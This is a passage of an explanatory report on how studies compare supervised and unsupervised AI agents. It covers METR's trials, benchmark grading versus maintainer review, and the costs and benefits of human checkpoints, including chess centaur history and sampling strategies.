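METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. In the results, which METR (2026) reported in February, negative figures mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
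| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The original group's estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable time saving, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, wrongly describes it as essentially unchanged. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in forty. But the developers also chose their tasks differently in the second trial, so the change doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

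METR considers the new data unreliable mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submitted only the first eight tasks, the measured saving would be 10%. The example is extreme, and developers' guesses about their own savings are unreliable, but withholding the tasks where AI helps most would make it look less useful than it is.

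METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from doing slow work by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the hardest of these tasks, the rest would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Working time was also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. A developer who spends an hour supervising three agents could report an hour for each task, 20 minutes for each, or only the minutes spent typing. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

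Both trials compare AI with no AI, so neither shows whether a developer should approve an agent's steps or let it work unattended. A trial that compared those options could have the same recruitment problem. Developers used to running agents unattended may refuse to join if they might have to approve every command, or may leave out the tasks where approval would be most tedious.

### Passing the tests and passing review

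Automated grading tends to make unattended agents look better than they are, because it checks only part of what a client or colleague wants. In March 2026 METR measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real issues in open-source software. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

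The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 24 of its changes, the gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate from 24% to 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The average gap METR found was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

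METR's error margins understate the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because they don't account for error in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could be between about 54% and 80%. In the example, that would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even a 16-point gap is large enough to change how one reads a benchmark score.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A human contributor would normally get comments and fix such faults, but the agents had only one attempt. The review therefore shows that test results alone overstate how much finished work an unattended agent delivers. It doesn't show how well the same agent would do if a reviewer could send the work back, which might make many of the rejected changes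 acceptable.

### Arms that differ in more than supervision

If each arm of an experiment uses a different model or product, a difference in their quality can look like an effect of supervision or autonomy. Chen and colleagues' comparison of Copilot with OpenHands has this problem, as does the comparison of Tendem with ChatGPT Agent. In the *Agent Laboratory* study, switching models improved the papers almost as much as human guidance did, so the error can be nearly as large as the effect being studied. According to *Tendem*, Toloka ran the service's agent without human experts on three public benchmarks, but not on the 94 client tasks.

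The choice of tasks can favour either side. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss found a 56% speedup when developers used AI to write a very basic web server. The developers could see the tests their code had to pass, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. Becker and colleagues' own trial may have the opposite bias, because its developers knew their large projects unusually well.

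HAS-Bench tests agents with and without a simulated human partner. To build it, Wu and colleagues selected 301 of 2,749 existing tasks and adapted them, favouring tasks with many different tool actions and several collaborating roles. This makes sense in a test of collaboration, but ordinary office work probably gives a human partner fewer chances to help.

Facts that only the simulated user knows can decide the result. In one HAS-Bench task, the user wants the cheapest economy flight but at first asks only for the cheapest flight. The agent that may ask questions learns which cabin the user wants. The autonomous agent may not ask, so it keeps the user's existing business-class booking and fails. A real unattended agent would often lack such facts too, so the result is still informative. But the user could have prevented the failure by adding the word "economy" to the request, which takes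 much less effort than supervising the agent throughout.

The safety scores have a similar problem. An agent counts as safe if it never takes a protected action without permission, but the autonomous agent has nobody to give permission. If a task requires such an action, the agent must either fail the task or break the rule. The average improvement of 26.9 points with a human partner therefore partly reflects how the test defines safety.

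The coding tasks are a fairer comparison because the agent gets the specification at the start. GPT-4.1 still had a higher success rate on them in partnership (52.2%) than alone (39.1%), so the human role probably has some value beyond supplying missing facts.

### Customers who are too helpful

Researchers often use a language model to play the customer because it is cheap and always available. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then compared the results with those of 31 simulators dealing with the same service agent.

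The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people measured against others scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic simulations.

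The bias also depends on task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users overstated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on challenging ones. The simulated users were also worse stand-ins for some groups, including speakers of Indian English, than for others.

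An unrealistically helpful simulated user can distort the comparison in opposite directions, depending on the test. In a test of unattended customer service, it makes the agent look better than it is. On HAS-Bench, the agent talks to the simulated user only when it has a human partner, so the extra help exaggerates the value of human involvement.

GPT-4.1 was both the default simulated user and the default judge on HAS-Bench, and the two models that gained most from partnership were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. They may be better at using help, but models from the same family might also communicate unusually well with each other, or the judge might score their style more highly. Wu and colleagues tried other simulated users on a subset of tasks, which is a useful check on the communication explanation, but a human judge would be a better check on bias in the scoring.

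### Hours and losses that nobody counts

An agent looks cheaper than it is when its subscription price is counted but the time people spend checking its results is not. Toloka's test recorded a median of six minutes for ChatGPT Agent but did not count the time a client would need to check whether the result was usable. If a client spent half an hour checking each result, at $60 an hour, each check would cost $30. Since 40.4% of ChatGPT Agent's results were good, the client would pay about $74 in checking time for each good one. The same checks would cost about $40 per good result from Tendem, because 74.5% of its results were good.

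Short studies are biased towards workflows with few checks because the time saved shows up immediately, while losses are often missed. A study needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss of a kind that happens once in 1,000 cases. It needs about 23,500 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of showing that a human check halves the loss rate from two per 1,000 to one. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and Toloka's had 94.

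Some damage also takes time to appear. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the software-analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, gains in individual output had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so they don't show that AI caused the extra incidents, but a study that ended with the first finished task could not have detected them.

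### Sellers and outdated models

A company that sells an AI product can influence a comparison without falsifying anything. It can choose tasks that suit its product, compare it with weak competitors, as Toloka may have done with cheap freelancers, and leave disappointing results unpublished. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that positive productivity results may be more likely to be published, particularly when vendors run the studies.

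Missing studies are hard to detect. In their update, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that studies are missing. But a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing from the pattern, gave an estimate of zero. The smaller experiments may instead have shown larger gains because their tasks were better suited to AI.

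Even an honest study may describe a model that few people still use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical papers. Randomised trials provide the most rigorous medical evidence, but that evidence is often the most out of date. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued.

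Slow research may not be the main reason. Among studies of model families still under development, randomised trials used models about as recent as those in other kinds of study, though this group included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend that trials adopt the newest model when they register their plans, or treat the model as a replaceable part. Researchers also need to report exactly which model they tested, since only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version.

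The problem extends beyond medicine. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which searched for papers that evaluate language models in applied fields, found that the median paper tested models well below the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of the test, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Results from an old model usually understate what an agent can now do alone. They could overstate or understate the value of a supervisor, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes but may also make better use of advice.

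### How to run a sound comparison

A sound comparison would use the same model, tools and starting information in every configuration. The researchers would fix the list of tasks first, then randomly assign each task to a copilot, an approval gate, exception supervision or no supervision. They would count unfinished tasks in their assigned groups, so that dropping hard cases could not improve a configuration's results.

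METR's experience suggests that recruitment needs as much care as the statistics. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving developers a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with AI or without it for the whole study. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

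Graders should not know which configuration produced each result, and they should grade some ordinary human work to show how strict they are. Researchers should record all human time, including instructions, approvals, waiting that prevents other work, corrections and the client's final check. They should follow up long enough for typical damage to appear, which could be a repeat complaint within a week or a software fault months later.

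The table compares some of the main studies against these conditions. Running the same tasks in every arm serves much the same purpose as random assignment if no worker sees a task twice.

| Study | Same model in every arm | Fair assignment | Blind grading | All human time counted | Later damage tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | No, one arm had no AI | Yes, by task | No, developers reported their own time | Developers' time only | No |
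| METR's follow-up | No, one arm had no AI | Partly, developers withheld tasks | No, developers reported their own time | Unreliable with parallel agents | No |
| HAS-Bench | Yes | Yes, same tasks | AI judge | No, the user was simulated | No |
| *Tendem* | No | Yes, same tasks | Yes | No, client's time left out | No |
| Alibaba, August 2024 | No, one arm had no agent | Yes, by worker | No, customers rated their own chats | No | Repeat contacts for seven days |
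| Demirer and colleagues | No | No, matched developers | No, counted output | No | No |
| MASAI breast screening | No, one arm had no AI | Yes, by patient | Outcome was a cancer diagnosis | Counted readings | Yes, for up to two years |

None of these studies meets all five conditions, and the one that held the model fixed simulated the person. A company with many similar cases is best placed to improve on them, because it can keep assigning cases at random during normal work. Alibaba's experiment covered 680,676 chats in one month, so a large customer service operation could reach 23,500 cases per arm without a special trial. It would still have to cap the size of the refunds an unsupervised agent could issue, since measuring expensive mistakes means letting some of them happen.

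## Do human checkpoints lose value as agents become more reliable?

Human checkpoints lose value as agents become more reliable if the task stays the same, because there are fewer errors to catch. But companies tend to give more reliable agents longer tasks and more authority, and both can make a check more valuable. Comparisons since 2023 don't show which effect is stronger. They suggest that checks lose value fastest when reviewers repeat judgments the AI already makes better, and keep their value when reviewers know something the AI doesn't.

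### What one check is worth

The average value of one check is

V = p × c × L − r − h

where p is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate, L is the loss avoided by catching an error, r is the cost of the review, and h is the average harm from reviewers wrongly changing good work.

Suppose a review costs $10, and leave h out for now.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Loss per error | Value of one check |
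|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | $500 | +$70 |
| 2.5% | 80% | $500 | $0 |
| 2% | 80% | $500 | −$2 |
| 2% | 40% | $500 | −$6 |
| 2% | 80% | $50,000 | +$790 |
| 2% | 40% | $50,000 | +$390 |

A tenfold fall in the agent's error rate turns a $70 gain from human review into a $2 loss. When an error would cost $50,000, however, review is worthwhile even if the reviewer misses most errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, review stays worthwhile until the agent makes fewer than one error in 4,000 cases.

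Reviewers also tend to check less carefully when they expect fewer errors, so the catch rate can fall along with the error rate. If a better agent cuts the error rate from 20% to 2% and the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, each check catches on average a twentieth as many errors as before. If the catch rate had stayed at 80%, it would have caught a tenth as many.

If reviewers also wrongly change 1% of correct results, at a cost of $500 each time, the expected harm h at a 2% error rate is $4.90 per result. The check that catches 80% of $500 errors then loses $6.90 instead of $2, and its break-even error rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%. As the agent improves, the benefit of checking shrinks, but this harm grows slightly because there are more correct results for reviewers to change wrongly.

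### Reviewers who get in the way

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue that this harm eventually outweighs the benefit of human review. Once a machine is much better than people at a decision, a person has few chances to improve its choice but many to make it worse. They call human intervention then an "asymmetric error channel". The physicians who edited AMIE's drafts may have been close to this point, since they made the diagnosis worse more often than better. In the pooled experiments, teams also did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human.

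Human time also becomes more expensive once review is the bottleneck, as it was at the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with its pull requests. If each finished job is worth $30, a company that makes an unnecessary check pays the reviewer's wages and also delays another $30 job.

### Chess with engines

Chess offers a historical test because programs, called engines, overtook people while some tournaments still let the two work together. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. Players called a human-engine team a centaur.

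Teams of humans and chess engines, known as centaurs, consistently finished first even though engines were already better than the best human players (Shoresh and Loewenstein, *Modeling the Centaur*, 2024). Two amateurs with three computers won the first freestyle chess tournament against teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005), so using the engines well evidently mattered more than chess skill.

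The tournaments are weaker evidence for the value of human help than this record suggests. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* identifies the second tournament's winner by its Hydra computer but calls its last-round opponent a centaur team, so it is unclear how much people contributed to the win.

The fourth event was also close. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, quotes the runner-up as saying that only two engines playing alone reached the ten-place final, although they made up 30% to 50% of the preliminary field. If engines alone were as good as centaurs, two or fewer would qualify by chance about 38% of the time at a 30% share and 5% at a 50% share. Both engines tied for third, and one would have tied for first if it had won its last game instead of losing it. The finalist with perhaps the most human input, an International Master,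 kept running short of time and finished near the bottom.

Centaurs did better in the sixth event, taking the top four places, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. But the winning team's leader had written one of the leading engines, so he was not a typical supervisor.

Individual moves provide more data than eight winners. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a newer engine to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines alone from the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's preferred move, 85 were by freestyle teams. But freestyle teams had slightly fewer than half of the best scores for average error, so human help did not clearly reduce the total damage from weaker moves. The events also had different time limits, which could have affected both measures.

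*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine chess tournaments. Ordinary chess skill did not predict success in the tournaments with engines, where skill at selecting, tuning and working with engines mattered instead. The centaurs played only other centaurs, so the study doesn't show whether they would have beaten engines playing alone.

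Chess engines have improved a great deal since the freestyle tournament series ended in 2008. Human partners may well make them play worse now, but the records end too early to show it.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used a chess simulation to test what happens as the machine becomes stronger than the human. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. With partners of similar strength, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Together they scored 0.48 to 0.50 when a chess engine acted as manager, and making that engine much stronger hardly helped. A manager that had learned which partner did better in which positions scored 0.54.

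The researchers then strengthened Leela in three steps. In the two most unequal teams, neither kind of manager did better than Leela alone. But an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game still found enough good moves from Maia, the weaker partner, to improve on Leela. The ordinary managers couldn't tell when Maia's moves would help. A human supervisor may face the same problem, though no people took part and no real supervisor can foresee an opponent's replies.

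### Longer tasks and larger losses

Unlike a chess engine, an agent usually gets harder work as it improves. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task correctly only 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 95% of the time, but on 500-step tasks its success rate would fall back to 61%.

Under the earlier assumptions of a $10 review, an 80% catch rate and a $500 loss, a check at the end of such a task is worth about $148, even though only one step in a hundred goes wrong. This calculation treats errors as independent and never repaired by the agent, so it probably understates how often agents that test their work succeed.

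The same arithmetic helps explain the gap between METR's two time horizons, which are the lengths of task, measured in skilled human time, that an agent completes 50% and 80% of the time. If agents failed at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, and it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. Real failure rates vary with the task, but a long 50% horizon is still a poor guide to how much work can safely go unchecked.

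The errors that remain may also be harder to detect. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had one model answer questions about financial reports while a stronger model, the verifier, scored the answers and returned some for revision. On a set of difficult questions, 13.5% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that reached it only after revision. The revisions may have removed the faults the verifier could detect and left the others, although questions that needed revision were probably harder to begin with.

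Hidden errors only partly justify keeping human checks, because an ordinary reviewer may miss them too. They are a stronger reason to change the check, for instance by having the reviewer compare the figures with the original report.

The loss from each error can grow faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a shop's agent becomes ten times as reliable, and the shop then lets it approve payments of $20,000 instead of $200. If the reviewer catches the same share of errors, each check prevents ten times as much loss on average.

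People also supply goals, which a more reliable agent can't always work out for itself. The traveller in HAS-Bench who wanted an economy seat had to tell the agent so. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect the human contribution to move towards setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. A company could keep people in these roles without having them approve every action.

### Has the human contribution shrunk since 2023?

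The table puts some of the main comparisons in order of the age of the model that worked alone.

| Model working alone | Task | With a person | AI alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Written diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 76% | 92% | AI-only score based on six cases |
| o1-mini, 2024 | Research papers (Schmidgall and colleagues) | 4.38 out of 10 | 3.8 out of 10 | Few papers, partly on different topics |
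| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Service, coding and research tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 35.6% | 18.7% | Simulated person with extra information |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Client tasks (*Tendem*) | 74.5% | 40.4% | Different agents |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | Office files (Tang and colleagues) | 80.7% | 61.0% | No test of the experts without AI |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Data science (Luo and colleagues) | 0.860 (best team) | 0.510 (best agent) | Teams had far more time |

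The table doesn't show whether people became more or less useful as models improved, because the studies used different measures and gave people different advantages. People lowered the score in 2023 and raised it in every later row, but a change in the tasks is a likelier explanation than the improvement in models. Researchers moved from short questions with all the facts supplied to longer tasks where people had more to add.

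The closest thing to a repeated test comes from two medical trials. Doctors using AI scored 16 points below the AI alone in Goh and colleagues' trial, but only two to eight points below it in Everett and colleagues' trial. The second trial used a newer model but also changed the workflow, so the model may not explain the difference.

Studies that tried several models on the same tasks avoid part of this problem. On HAS-Bench's coding tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 39.1% alone and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26.1%, but both solved 52.2% with a simulated human partner, so the weaker of the two gained twice as much. Llama-3.1-8B, by far the weakest model, solved 1.7% with or without the partner, even though the partner took 41% of the steps.

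An agent may need a certain level of ability before it can use help, after which better agents need less of it. But the other two models don't fit this explanation neatly. GPT-4.1-mini working alone was nearly as good as GPT-4.1 but gained only 7.8 points with help, and DeepSeek-V3 working alone was weaker than Claude but gained only 8.7. All five models also came out within about a year, which is too short to show a long-term trend.

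The results are clearer when the person and the machine answer the same question. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did about as well as an AI that was right 75% of the time, but about ten points worse than one that was right 85% of the time. The partnership between Maia and Leela stopped helping as Leela improved. In HAS-Bench, by contrast, the simulated person often had facts the agent lacked. A manager deciding whether to keep a check should therefore consider both how often the agent is right and what the reviewer knows that the agent doesn't.

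### When a capable agent asks for help

An agent that involves people only where they can help would save much of their time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a small maze with two characters, one moved by a model and the other by a person. The team won when either character reached the target, but only one could move per turn. The model could move its own character, give the person the move with a suggested direction, or let the person choose the direction.

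The researchers varied which side started closer across 480 games, making the two routes equal in length or one side's route two steps shorter. They also tested each model alone on 50 mazes.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Person involved first when routes were equal | Person involved first when the person was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 82.5% |
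| Command A+ | 100% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mainly when doing so would shorten the route. Command R, a 2024 model, involved the person slightly less often when the person was closer than when the routes were equal. Counting requests for help would not show this difference, because a weak agent may ask often but at the wrong times.

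The result is encouraging for checks that an agent requests itself, but it is far from showing that such checks are safe. The model could see the whole maze and work out who was closer, whereas an agent in an office may not know that it has misunderstood a policy. A wrong choice also did little harm, because the longer route took seven moves and the team had ten turns. Four of the paper's authors played all the human parts, and the study included only one weak model, so it can't establish that greater ability caused the more selective requests.

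Even the best models failed to involve the closer person in 17.5% of the relevant first moves. If an agent failed to refer the same share of dangerous payments to a clerk, the shop would still need another safeguard.

### How many checks it takes to stop checking

Cho and Sun use human checks to decide how much of an agent's work can skip human review. In their workflow, a verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the model that wrote the answer can revise it for up to ten rounds. A rule sets the score required for release and the number of rounds allowed. Answers that meet the rule go out without human review, and people handle the remaining questions.

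Before a rule is used, experts judge a sample of the answers it would release. The rule passes only if a statistical test gives strong enough evidence that its error rate is below a chosen limit. In the main case study, the limit was 5%, and the method allowed at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule that exceeded it.

A company testing a single rule would need 45 correct answers in a row to be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers the rule releases are wrong (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). It would need about 230 for a 1% limit and 2,300 for a 0.1% limit. Cho and Sun needed many more because they tested 30 rules at once and even their best rule released some errors. By a rough calculation, only about one evaluation in eight tested the required score that proved safe, because the looser requirements released far more answers.

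| Expert evaluations | Average share of questions automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |

With 1,000 evaluations, the test approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it nearly always approved the same rule, which required a perfect score within ten attempts. The additional evaluations gave the company enough evidence to use the models' existing abilities, which had not improved between these trials.

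The upfront cost could be worthwhile for a company with many similar questions. If each evaluation costs $10 and each expert answer costs $20, the 5,000 evaluations cost $50,000 and save about $4.83 per later question. They would pay for themselves after roughly 10,300 questions, not counting the costs of computing and released errors.

A more reliable agent needs fewer evaluations because its error rate is further below the error limit. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1 / d², where d is the gap between the error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, an agent with a 5% error rate needed 600 evaluations to reliably reach the desired level of automation, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. A company that tightens its limit as the stakes rise can lose this advantage. On the difficult financial questions, even 800 evaluations were too few to approve any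 rule at a 5% limit, although the best rule's measured error rate was only about 1.5%.

The case study's labels came from a benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, with further checks by an AI tool and a researcher, rather than from practising financial experts. Such experts might disagree about more answers, which would make a rule harder to approve. The guarantee applies only while the models and the mix of questions stay the same. A company that installs a new model every few months would have to repeat the test, even if it expected the new model to be better.

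### From checking everything to checking a few

Many companies can check a random sample of an agent's results to measure how often it fails, and always review the cases where an error would do the most harm. The Swedish breast-screening trial similarly used a second radiologist mainly for high-risk scans.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, all with a 2% error rate. An error costs $500 in 9,900 of them and $50,000 in the other 100. A check still costs $10 and catches 80% of errors.

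| Checks | Number per month | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | $59,200 |
| A random 1% | 100 | About $590 |
| Large decisions only | 100 | $79,000 |
| Large decisions and 500 random small ones | 600 | $78,000 |

Checking only the large decisions gives the highest value. Adding the small sample costs another $1,000 but gives the company an early warning if the error rate rises. At a 2% error rate, reviewers would find about one error in the sample every four days. If a software update raised the rate to 20%, they would find two or three a day. The extra errors would cost about $30,000 a day, so detecting the problem a day sooner could save many times the cost of the sample.

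Random checks measure losses but prevent few of them, so they work best when the company can reverse mistakes. Like small trials, they are also likely to miss rare mistakes, such as the fraudulent refund in the shop example.

Targeted review depends on identifying the risky cases in advance, and an AI's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases those are. Cho and Sun tried releasing answers after the verifier had scored them at least 0.95 in five consecutive rounds, and 5.7% were still wrong. Payment size is easier to measure, but a limit has to apply to the total paid. Otherwise, an agent could send ten $190 payments to the same fraudster without triggering a $200 limit.

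The sampling rate can change as evidence accumulates. A company might check everything at first, move to a sample after a long run of good results, and return to full review after a serious error or a change of model. It should still review a small random sample of the cases it considers safe, because reviewing only the suspicious ones would never reveal the errors its risk rules missed.
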